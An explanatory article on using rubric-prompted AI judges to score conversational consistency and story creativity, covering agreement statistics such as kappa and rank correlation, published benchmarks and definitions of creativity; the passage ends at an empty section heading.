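# Using rubric-prompted AI judges to evaluate logical consistency and creativity

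## What a rubric-prompted AI judge does and how agreement is measured

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score, label or compare texts written by people or other models. A rubric-prompted judge uses a rubric, a written list of the qualities to look for and what earns each score. Researchers use these judges when no program can check an answer, as with essays, summaries, chatbot replies and stories. The scores help decide which model counts as better, and *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes a growing use of rubrics in training models as well as in evaluating them. Rubrics come from educational assessment and are much older than language models. Much of the vocabulary for checking AI judges also comes from educational assessment, and from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits.

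People ask such judges to assess qualities as different as consistency and creativity. A text or conversation is consistent if it does not contradict itself. A story is creative, roughly, if it is new and the novelty works. Neither quality can be reduced to a formula, though for different reasons.

### The prompt and the reply

A judge's prompt usually has four parts: the task, the text, the rubric and the output format. An invented prompt for a short story could look like this:

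> **Task.** Judge the short story below only on the two criteria in the rubric.
>
> **Story.** Mara had kept the light at Skerry Point for thirty years and had never learned to swim. […] On the last night of the season she dived from the rocks, swam out to the sinking boat and brought the boy home.
>
> **Rubric.** *Consistency (pass or fail):* pass the story if no statement in it contradicts another. *Originality (1 to 5):* 1 = stock plot and stock images; 3 = a familiar plot with one unexpected turn; 5 = both the premise and its treatment would surprise a well-read reader.
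>
> **Output.** For each criterion, give a one-sentence reason that quotes the story, then the score.

A model might return "fail" for consistency, explaining that Mara "had never learned to swim" but later swims to the boat. It might give a 2 for originality, explaining that a rescue at sea is a familiar ending. Consistency and originality are the criteria, and the descriptions attached to scores 1, 3 and 5 are anchors. The scores go into the results, and the explanations help a person check them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) require a written explanation with every verdict in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of scoring, but they warn that models produce these explanations after the fact and that the explanations do not replace human review.

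Published rubrics look much the same. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) had models score stories for "logicality", or how far they obey common sense. A story "full of absurd things" gets 1, one that "roughly makes sense" gets 3, and one that breaks no rule of common sense gets 5. Prompts vary a good deal in how much of this detail they include.

A criterion can be binary (pass or fail), ordinal (ordered levels, such as 1 to 5) or nominal (unordered categories, such as a story's genre). A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric produces a separate score for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer analytic rubrics, partly because of the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its scores for others. For example, a beautifully written story may get a high score for plot even when its plot is weak.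 Their toolkit sends each criterion to the model in a separate call, so the prompt above would become two.

### Why a formula does not work

Before language models could act as judges, researchers mostly scored generated text by word overlap. BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, both count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference answer written by a person. This takes little computation and gives the same score every time, but it requires a reference and relies on good answers resembling one another.

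The method fails for consistency because a single word can create a contradiction. If the reference is "The mayor resigned on Tuesday", then "The mayor never resigned on Tuesday" contains every word of it. A reference story also doesn't help show whether a story contradicts itself, because both of the statements to compare are in the story being judged. The method fails for creativity because two excellent stories about a lighthouse keeper may share almost no phrases, and a story that closely matches the reference is unlikely to be original.

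Even when reference summaries exist, a prompted model can match human ratings more closely than a word-overlap metric does. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. In SummEval, "consistency" means that the summary agrees with the article, which is related to but different from self-consistency. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, had a rank correlation of 0.115 with the human consistency ratings, where 0 is no relation and 1 is identical order. A prompted GPT-4 reached 0.507.

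An AI judge can therefore attempt both criteria, but they differ in kind. Someone who doubts the verdict on Mara can compare the two sentences, and most disputes will then be about whether they can be reconciled (perhaps she learned during the winter). Pointing to particular sentences can't settle whether a story is original, because that depends on what the reader has read before and enjoys, so two careful people can disagree without either being mistaken. Murugadoss and colleagues also separate the two when they sort 34 criteria from eight benchmarks, placing logical coherence under "integrity" and surprise in a story under "engagement".

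Human ratings on SummEval give this some support. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) estimated how well one expert's scores match another's and got 0.90 for consistency and 0.45 for relevance. Relevance is whether a summary picked out the important content, which leaves more to the reader's judgment. However, the experts had seen each other's first-round scores before settling on their final ones. Crowdworkers, who rated the same summaries once and anonymously, had agreement near 0.50 on both criteria. A checkable criterion probably makes close agreement possible, but raters still have to check the summaries against it.

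### Where the method came from

Two papers from 2023 introduced most of the methods AI judges use today. In *G-Eval*, Liu and colleagues gave a model a task description and a definition of one criterion, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score. They found that models tend to give many texts the same score, often 3 on a five-point scale, and return whole numbers even when asked for decimals. So they multiplied each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it and added the results. If a model assigns 60% to 3 and 40% to 4, for example, the final score is 3.4. These finer scores separate texts that would otherwise tie.

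A few months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on conversations. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result did much to make the method respectable. But the voters and the judge gave only an overall preference, and the paper acknowledges that this combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, which it lists as a limitation.

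Rubric scoring takes that number apart again. *RubricHub* (2026) points to several later benchmarks in which experts wrote the rubrics, and the practice has spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of conference papers and analysed 3,334 on text generation. AI judges of any kind appeared in fewer than 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the years they covered, and only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the AI judge against human ratings. (On a hand-labelled sample of 110 papers, the automatic extraction matched people 95% of the time on whether a paper used an AI judge.)

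Zheng and colleagues also tested the two basic ways of asking. In pointwise scoring, the judge gets one text at a time and scores it or answers questions about it. The lighthouse prompt is pointwise. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences more easily, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 10 stories make 45 pairs and 100 stories make 4,950. Pointwise scoring scales well, though absolute scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds listwise ranking, in which the judge orders a whole set, and compares all three methods by converting every result into pairs, where the text with the higher score or rank wins.

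### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if its scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the run, the wording of the prompt or the rater. It is valid if its scores measure the quality they are meant to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) takes both ideas from measurement theory in the social sciences and connects them to random error, which makes scores vary and reduces reliability, and systematic error, which shifts scores the same way every time and reduces validity. A judge with high severity, which marks everything a point lower than people do, can therefore be perfectly reliable despite its systematic error.

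Validity also depends on defining the quality being scored. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a chain from a loose background concept ("creativity") to the precise definition a researcher adopts, then to a scoring procedure, and finally to scores. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use AI judges, builds on the same chain and treats a measurement as valid when one can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the adopted definition. In rubric scoring, the rubric has to state that definition.

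Getting the same score from a judge twice is weak evidence that the score means anything, because a judge can be consistent and still miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to each claim. Some edits changed only the style and should have left the verdict alone. Others changed how much the claim covered or how firmly it was put, and human annotators had confirmed that these should change the verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the style edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The experiment covers only scientific overclaiming, and the rates may be quite different for stories.

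The usual evidence for a judge's validity is its agreement with people, which can depend on who those people are. Narayanan scored all 1,600 SummEval summaries with one judge and compared the results with ratings from experts and crowdworkers. Averaged over four criteria, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker predicted the rest of their group fairly well (about 0.62), so they were reliably measuring something else rather than answering at random. An agreement figure therefore applies to a judge and a particular group of raters, and is limited by how much those raters agree with each other.

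### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters agree by luck, and when one answer is much more common than the other they agree by luck very often. Kappa corrects for this. As Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, set it out, the general formula is

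κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. In Cohen's kappa, the standard version for two raters, chance means that each rater hands out answers at random while keeping to their own overall rate of passes and fails.

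Suppose a judge and a human each read 100 stories, each pass 90, and agree on 84.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two raters who each passed 90% of stories at random would both pass a given story with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The judge caught only two of the ten stories that the human failed. A judge that passed every story would agree with the human 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

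Kappa can also be misleading, because a few disagreements can make it very low when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027. The extracts contained too few exceptions to show whether the raters could spot one, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. If chance means that both raters toss a fair coin, the 84% agreement in the story example gives a kappa of 0.68. A reader needs the percentage, the kappa and preferably the whole table. Vanbelle and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer, which in the story example is 91% for passes and 20% for fails.

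In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of comparisons when ties were left out. Chance agreement is then 50%, so the same correction gives 0.70. With ties counted, agreement was 66% against a chance level of 33%, which gives 0.49. Leaving out the ties removed more than a third of the comparisons, presumably the closest ones.

Other measures extend the idea to more raters and longer scales:

- **Fleiss' kappa** handles three or more raters by averaging over all pairs. It assumes that the raters share one overall pass rate, so despite its reputation it is not quite Cohen's kappa for groups.
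- **Krippendorff's alpha** divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It makes a small correction for sample size, copes with missing ratings, and has versions for categories, ordered levels and numbers.
- **Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use the quadratic form, in which the penalty is the square of the distance between two scores divided by the square of the scale's full range. On a scale of 1 to 5, a one-point miss costs 1/16 as much as a four-point miss.
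- **The intraclass correlation** (ICC) is for numerical scores. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between raters and plain error. Like kappa it depends on the material: the same raters will get a lower value on 50 similar stories than on 50 very uneven ones.

Rank correlations measure how similarly two raters order the texts, regardless of whether their scores match. Spearman's correlation converts each rater's scores to ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of texts that both raters order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. If a human ranks four stories A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, they order five of the six pairs the same way and one in opposite ways. Tau is then (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, while Spearman's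 correlation is 0.80, so the two are not interchangeable.

Tied scores make agreement harder to measure. When Liu and colleagues removed the probability weighting from their GPT-4 judge, it gave whole-number scores with many ties. Kendall's tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446, while Spearman's correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.502. Liu and colleagues attributed the rise to how tau treats tied pairs, not to better judging. Tau-b, a common variant, adjusts for ties.

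Rank correlation also doesn't measure how severe a judge is. A judge that scores every story exactly one point lower than a human does has a perfect Spearman correlation with the human but an exact agreement of zero. The difference is harmless when the scores are used to choose the best of several stories, but if stories scoring below 3 are discarded, the judge will reject stories that the human gave a 3.

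Any of these measures can apply to individual texts (item-level agreement) or to the ranking of the models that wrote them (system-level agreement). System-level agreement is usually easier to get because errors on single texts partly cancel in an average. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check the reports of three research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order. They agreed on 78.5% of the individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, and only one judge found a statistically significant gap between the top two systems.

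## Checking whether a conversation is consistent

In the lighthouse story, consistency meant that no statement contradicted another. In a conversation, it can mean at least four things. A speaker can be consistent with their own earlier statements, or with a persona or instructions they were given. Their statements can agree with the facts or with a tool result, which is the data a model gets back when it calls an outside program such as a timetable lookup. Each turn can also follow sensibly from the one before.

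These meanings often lead to different verdicts. Suppose a rail company instructs its chatbot never to recommend a rival operator. A timetable tool shows that the last Friday train leaves at 21:40 and that tickets cost £18 and are on sale at the station. It also shows that a rival's coach costs £9. A customer asks when the last train leaves, whether there is a cheaper way to travel, whether bikes can go on board, and then, again, when the last train leaves.

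| Chatbot's reply | Own statements | Instructions | Tool result | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The last train leaves at 22:10." | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| 2. "Yes, the rival coach is only £9." | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 3. "Tickets are on sale at the station." | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| 4. "The last train leaves at 21:40." | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |

A different reply fails under each meaning of "consistent". Reply 4 is true and fails only because reply 1 was false. If the rubric doesn't define "consistent", a judge could reasonably fail any of the four replies, so the rubric has to specify which meaning applies and include what the judge should compare the replies against.

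Researchers studied contradictions in dialogue before AI judges existed. Dialogue NLI (2019) is a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on the other. DECODE (2021) contains whole dialogues in which people deliberately wrote contradictions. Researchers used both to train classifiers, models that assign one of a few fixed labels. More recently, researchers have mostly prompted a general language model instead, partly because it can also read a persona or a long conversation history.

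### Checking one statement at a time

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models that play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. Each model gets a written persona and tends to drift from it. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may become cheerful after one reply from the therapist. The researchers wanted to score this drift and also use the score as a training signal.

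Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, makes only yes-or-no decisions. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the judge finds statement y consistent with reference x, and 0 if it does not. For a speaker with persona P and lines r₁ to r_T, the first score is

prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

which is the share of lines that fit the persona. The judge sees the persona and one line without the rest of the conversation. It describes the intention behind the line in a sentence, then answers YES if the line contradicts the persona and NO if it does not. If the rail company's instruction is the persona, the chatbot gets 3/4.

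The second score compares lines with each other:

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The sum runs from the second line to the last, and the minimum is over all earlier lines i. A line therefore counts as consistent only if it conflicts with nothing the speaker has already said. The chatbot's second and third replies pass and its fourth fails, which gives 2/3.

The third score, Q&A consistency, is meant to catch drift that no single line reveals. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, with correct answers. At each turn, the speaking model answers all five and the judge marks the answers. The score is the share of correct answers across all questions and turns. If a patient's persona avoids crowds but the patient has been talking eagerly about parties, the answer to a question about social settings should show the change. But the speaking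 model has access to its persona when it answers, so it can answer correctly even after the conversation has drifted.

All three scores are averages, so they can hide serious contradictions. A speaker who flatly contradicts themselves once in 40 lines still gets 38/39, or 0.97, for line-to-line consistency. This score also depends on the order of the lines. Suppose someone says they have no children and then mentions their daughter in each of the next four lines. All four later lines conflict with the first, so the score is 0. If they say the same five lines but mention having no children last, the score is 3/4, even though the same four pairs of lines conflict.

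Judging lines in isolation causes a different problem, because the judge can pass a line that builds on an earlier contradiction. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a persona named Ethan grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In conversation he claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work for a search-and-rescue non-profit, and the judge correctly finds a contradiction. It also fails his next line, about rescuing a hiker. But it passes the line after that, about how he joined the non-profit, because on its own it sounds like something an environmentalist would say. Ethan scores 0.6 because three of his five lines pass, although all five are about the same invented job.

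### The cost of comparing every pair

Taken literally, the line-to-line formula compares every statement with every earlier one. That gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n statements, or 190 pairs for 20 statements.

Suppose the speaker never contradicts themselves and the judge wrongly reports a conflict in 2% of pairs. Across 190 pairs, the judge would raise an average of 190 × 0.02 = 3.8 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 98%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,700 pairs. Real errors are probably not independent, since one ambiguous sentence may seem to conflict with several others. That would concentrate the false alarms in fewer conversations, but the average would still be 3.8 per conversation.

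False alarms can also make long conversations look less consistent than short ones. With the same 2% error rate, a perfectly consistent speaker would get an average line-to-line score of about 0.82 after 20 statements and 0.58 after 60. A researcher could easily conclude that the model loses track of what it has said, when the score fell only because there were more comparisons.

Abdulhai and colleagues use one call for each new line after the first, rather than one for each pair. Their judge reads the conversation so far and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one. Twenty statements take 19 calls. If 2% of calls produced a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms would be 0.38, and the chance of at least one would be about 32%. But the error rate per call may be higher than the rate per pair, because each call covers up to 19 comparisons.

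### Scoring the whole conversation

The alternative is to give the judge the whole conversation and an anchored scale. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare real meetings and debates with versions written by language models. Each model read 30 turns of a real conversation, a summary of the earlier turns and notes on the participants, then wrote the next 30 turns. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the new turns for consistency from 1 to 10.

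The anchors cover more than contradiction. Scores of 1 to 3 are for severe failures, such as contradicting earlier turns or introducing irrelevant content. A conversation that stays on topic and avoids direct contradictions but "lacks depth or precision" gets only a 5 or 6. A 10 requires complete logical alignment and a "contextually optimal" continuation. The bands overlap, so a 3 or a 5 can fall under two descriptions.

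The judge also counted the turns that showed each of ten behaviours, including logical contradiction, misunderstanding and repetition. These counts showed differences that the overall score did not. Real conversations averaged 5.2 for consistency, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on human conversations averaged 5.3 when it wrote one turn at a time. But the trained model repeated itself in 3.76 of every 30 turns, compared with 0.71 for people.

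In Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, the judge has a narrower task. They tested nine models as assistants that use tools to handle an opening request and two follow-ups, and had a judge score each dialogue on five qualities in separate calls. For consistency, the judge works through these steps:

1. List the facts from tools that the assistant used, such as values and names.
2. Follow each fact through the conversation.
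3. Sort the references into stable and inconsistent ones, quoting both the earlier and the later statement for every inconsistency.
4. Choose a score: 1.0 for no inconsistencies, 0.75 for a minor one with no real effect, 0.5 for one that affects reliability, 0.25 for major contradictions, and 0 for repeated or severe ones. If in doubt between two scores, take the lower.

Because the judge has to quote both statements, a person can check the verdict without rereading the transcript. However, the paper's definition of consistency does not match the prompt. The paper defines it as agreement between the assistant's claims and the tool outputs, but under the prompt, the judge must ignore whether the assistant read the tool correctly and look only for changes in what the assistant says. The rail chatbot could keep repeating 22:10 and get full marks under this rubric.

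A judge with the whole transcript can also report when a speaker goes wrong. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026) had pairs of voice models talk for a minute in assigned roles, such as doctor and patient. A judge scored how well each model kept to its role and noted when it first entered the role and when it left. PersonaPlex never entered its role in more than half of its conversations with a copy of itself, but rarely left the role once it had entered. Raon-SpeechChat entered its role within about ten seconds, but then left it in more than half of its conversations with a copy of itself. A single adherence score does not separate these two problems, which probably need different fixes.

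The conversation partner also affects the score. When Kim and colleagues instructed the partner to keep wandering off topic, PersonaPlex's adherence fell from 0.51 to 0.29, while Raon-SpeechChat's rose from 0.68 to 0.83. Persona consistency scores are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same partners.

### Checking against criteria written for one conversation

In some benchmarks, people identify the potential contradiction in advance. MultiChallenge, a test of chatbots in long written conversations, has a category called self-coherence and grades each conversation with a single yes-or-no question. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to speech and uses several questions per conversation.

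In one benchmark, 47 people talked to a voice model until it failed in a particular way, such as by contradicting itself. Each person then wrote yes-or-no criteria for a good final reply. Every model tested receives the same conversation history and produces only the last reply. An AI judge checks a written version of that reply against the criteria, and the model passes if the reply meets all of them. The benchmark has 452 conversations and 1,712 criteria.

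Gosai and colleagues test self-coherence by looking for cases where a model abandons something it said earlier without good reason, often because the user has questioned it. Changing an answer in response to new evidence is acceptable. The best model passed only 54% of these conversations. The paper lists 117 of them, but the reported pass rates fit only a total of 83. Another category is listed with 83, so the two counts were probably swapped.

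This is easier for the judge than searching a transcript for contradictions. A criterion for the rail chatbot might be "the reply gives 21:40 as the time of the last train". The judge can check that without working out which of the chatbot's statements matter. However, people have to write new criteria for every conversation, and the judge may miss contradictions they did not anticipate.

### How closely judges match people

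The available comparisons with human ratings use different measures, so the figures below are not a ranking.

| Source | What the judge decides | Human ratings | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Yes or no, averaged over three consistency scores | 75 questions about short extracts, 30 raters | 80%, kappa 0.55 | 73%, kappa 0.30 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Consistency of 30 turns, from 1 to 10 | 54 conversations, 5 raters | Spearman 0.55 | Spearman 0.52 |
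| Kamoi and colleagues | Number of contradictory turns | 36 conversations (1,080 turns), 5 raters | Spearman 0.04 | Spearman 0.21 |
| Gholami and colleagues | Five qualities, including consistency | – | weighted kappa 0.53 | – |
| Gosai and colleagues | Whether a reply meets a written criterion | 1,712 verdicts | kappa 0.87 | – |

Abdulhai and colleagues' raters scored extracts from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as consistent. The judge agreed with the raters most often on whether lines conflicted with each other (90–94%, depending on the type of conversation), less often on whether lines fitted the persona (75–90%), and least often on the Q&A score (50–78%). The raters agreed little with one another, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.26 for the three types of conversation.

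The paper concludes that the judge is more reliable than the human raters, but its figures are too inconsistent to support this strongly. The judge has the higher average kappa in both the text and the tables, but the text gives 0.40 for the judge and 0.06 for people, while the tables give 0.55 and 0.30. One row of the tables also lists 49.6% agreement next to a kappa of 0.504. Kappa can't be higher than the percentage agreement if both come from the same ratings, so the two columns must come from different calculations.

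Five PhD students gave scores on the 1-to-10 scale, using the same instructions as the judge, o4-mini. Kamoi and colleagues compared each student's scores with the average of the other four and got a mean correlation of 0.52, slightly below the judge's 0.55. The judge's correlation with the students depends heavily on the model. With the same rubric, Claude Opus 4 had a correlation of 0.22, and two versions of GPT-5.1 had 0.24 and 0.28. The researchers chose o4-mini because it did best on these same ratings, so its 0.55 is probably slightly too high.

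The same judge's counts of contradictory turns had almost no relation to the students' counts. The students marked an average of only six contradictory turns out of 1,080, which is too few to show that o4-mini can't recognise a contradiction. Their agreement with each other was not statistically distinguishable from zero either. GPT-5.1's counts had a higher correlation with the students' (0.29), but it marked 12 to 15 turns, at least twice as many as they did.

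When contradictions are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the real contradictions a judge finds. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of the consistent turns in this sample would raise about 21 false alarms and catch at most six real contradictions. Anyone reporting how often a model contradicts itself has to correct for such errors, and a later section explains how.

The kappa of 0.87 in Gosai and colleagues' test is by far the strongest result, but it covers all four categories of the benchmark, so the figure for self-coherence alone could be different. Five other judge models had kappas between 0.77 and 0.87, which suggests that the written criteria matter more than the choice of judge. Gholami and colleagues' figure of 0.53 also combines several qualities, so the figure for consistency alone could be much higher or lower.

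The differences in the table most likely come from how much the judge has to search, but this reading would be wrong if they came mostly from the material.

 

In Gosai and colleagues' test, a person has already defined what counts as a failure, while a judge counting contradictory turns has to find both turns in every contradiction itself.

### Long transcripts and missing evidence

Long transcripts make that search harder, and none of the agreement figures above is broken down by length. The nearest evidence is about the models being tested, not the judges. In Gosai and colleagues' benchmark, the average pass rate for self-coherence fell from 33% when the user had spoken for up to a minute to 20% when they had spoken for three to five minutes. Judges are also language models and may have similar trouble, but this result doesn't measure that.

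Splitting a transcript into shorter pieces can remove evidence a judge needs. Gholami and colleagues use a separate judge to decide whether the assistant fulfilled each request, and give it only the part of the conversation that belongs to that request. In one dialogue, a tool reported that the user's wallet held 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC, two cryptocurrencies. The user then asked for a breakdown, a second tool returned an empty list, and the assistant repeated the earlier balances. The judge saw only the empty list and called the balances fabricated. They had come from the first tool, though the assistant should have mentioned that the two results conflicted.

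The evidence can also be wrong. In another dialogue, a time-zone converter used the winter offset for a date in September and put a meeting at 8:00 Pacific time. The assistant gave the correct time, 9:00, and the judge failed the answer for disagreeing with the tool. If a tool can make mistakes, the rubric needs separate criteria for agreeing with the tool and agreeing with the facts.

### Legitimate changes of mind

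People learn things, correct themselves and change their minds, and a simple contradiction check penalises all of these. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may punish justified changes in tone or perspective. This matters most for their simulated patients and students, since therapy and teaching are supposed to change people. It is unrealistic for a patient to recover after one kind remark or to never improve, but a judge comparing replies with a fixed persona can't tell reasonable progress from drift.

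The rubric in Gholami and colleagues' benchmark has a similar flaw. It counts any change to a tool-derived fact as inconsistent, even a correction, and scores recovery from errors under a different criterion. An assistant that gives the wrong train time and sticks to it can get 1.0, while one that apologises and corrects it can lose points. It is better to exclude justified changes, as Gosai and colleagues do. A general rubric could have the judge choose between "no conflict", "conflict with a stated reason" and "conflict without a reason", and quote any stated reason.

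If a simulated user is meant to imitate people, it should contradict itself as often as people do, so a perfect consistency score can be a bad sign. Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the human user in 25 real chatbot conversations. Their judge found an average of 0.52 contradictions per conversation by the real users and none by the simulated users.

### Implied contradictions

Some contradictions only appear after an inference. If someone says they are allergic to peanuts and later praises peanut butter, a reader has to know that peanut butter contains peanuts to see the contradiction. Other contradictions involve more than two statements. Someone might say that they have lived in only two cities, that they grew up in Oslo, that they lived in Lima as a student, and that they later spent five years living in Cairo. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all four can't.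 A judge that only compares pairs of statements will miss this contradiction, however accurate it is on each pair, while a judge that reads the whole conversation might catch it.

Prompts often ask judges to look for obvious contradictions. Abdulhai and colleagues ask for a "CLEAR conflict" between lines, and Kamoi and colleagues ask for statements that "directly contradict" earlier ones. This wording probably reduces false alarms, but it also encourages judges to overlook contradictions that take some inference to detect.

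Judges can also infer a contradiction that isn't there. In one of Kamoi and colleagues' examples, a design team discusses whether a remote control will work when pointed at a wall. A colleague mentions walls with carpets on them, and the industrial designer agrees that these absorb all the light. Two turns later the designer says that walls reflect infrared light, and o4-mini marks a logical contradiction. In context, the two remarks are compatible, because the designer was talking only about carpeted walls in the first and about walls in general in the second.

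### Relevance mistaken for consistency

A judge can also lower a consistency score because a conversation is rambling, vague or dull. The 1-to-10 scale from Kamoi and colleagues encourages this because its anchors include relevance and depth of reasoning. Real conversations in their study averaged only 5.2, yet the same judge found just 0.17 logical contradictions per 30 turns, or about one in every six conversations. It found unclear intentions (1.35 turns per 30) and evasive answers (1.24) far more often, so most of the lost points probably have little to do with speakers contradicting themselves.

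Gholami and colleagues prevent this by telling the judge which qualities to leave to other criteria. This makes the score easier to interpret, but an assistant can score well without being much help. A conversation in which the assistant never reuses a fact from a tool automatically gets 1.0. In one dialogue, a user wanted to know about a Samsung phone, and the tool returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests and got a perfect consistency score. Across the benchmark, it had the highest average consistency of the nine models (0.92) but fulfilled 56% of requests, the second-lowest share.

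## Turning story creativity into questions a judge can answer

A rubric for creativity has to define what makes a story creative, because a judge can't find creativity by comparing statements, as it can with contradictions. Most rubrics borrow their definition from psychology or philosophy, and the choice of definition affects which stories score well.

### Three definitions

Psychologists usually define something as creative if it is both original and effective, which Runco and Jaeger called "the standard definition" in 2012. Requiring effectiveness excludes what Kant called "original nonsense". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but doesn't deserve to be called creative. The philosopher Margaret Boden instead requires a creative product to be new, surprising and valuable.

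Another set of terms comes from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (1966), which measure the creativity of people rather than texts. A test might ask a person to think of unusual uses for an everyday object. Fluency is the number of meaningful ideas they produce, flexibility is the variety of categories the ideas fall into, originality is how unusual the ideas are, and elaboration is how much detail they contain.

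Three invented stories about a lighthouse keeper would do very differently under these definitions.

| Story | Original and effective | New, surprising and valuable | Torrance's four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeper rescues a boy. The plot is familiar, but five villagers each tell it in rich detail. | Effective only | Valuable only | High flexibility and elaboration, low originality |
| A keeper's fuel records appear in random order. Nobody has written anything like it, and nobody can follow it. | Original only | New and surprising only | High originality, low elaboration |
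| A keeper trains the machine that will replace her. The premise is fresh and the writing is good, but readers see every turn coming. | Both | New and valuable only | High originality, the rest depends on the telling |

Only the third story meets the standard definition, and none of them meets Boden's. If a rubric simply adds up scores for Torrance's four qualities, the familiar rescue could easily score highest.

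Some philosophers would defend the fuel records. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to work as intended. They argue that it may still be creative, though it is no good even as a torture device. By the same reasoning, an experimental story can be creative even if it fails completely, and a judge using a rubric that requires effectiveness will not recognize that creativity.

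Novelty also needs a point of comparison. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus was creative in the first sense even if Leibniz invented it first. But a judge with only the story can't tell what the author had already read, so it makes more sense to ask the judge whether the story would be new to a reader, and preferably to specify what kind of reader.

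Definitions tend to become narrower when researchers write them into prompts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave a judge 11 short definitions, one per call, drawn mostly from these three traditions. Boden's idea of surprise includes breaking the rules of a style, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the rule that music must begin and end in the same key. The prompt defines surprise by whether the content takes an unexpected turn, so a story might get no credit for an unusual form.

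The meaning of "fluency" changes even more. Torrance used it to mean a count of ideas, but in this prompt it mainly means smooth, grammatical prose with a logical flow. A polished story with one idea would score high on the prompt's version of fluency and low on Torrance's. The judge's overall creativity score also correlated most closely with elaboration, while the human raters' scores correlated most closely with qualities such as novelty and surprise.

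### Rating creativity without a definition

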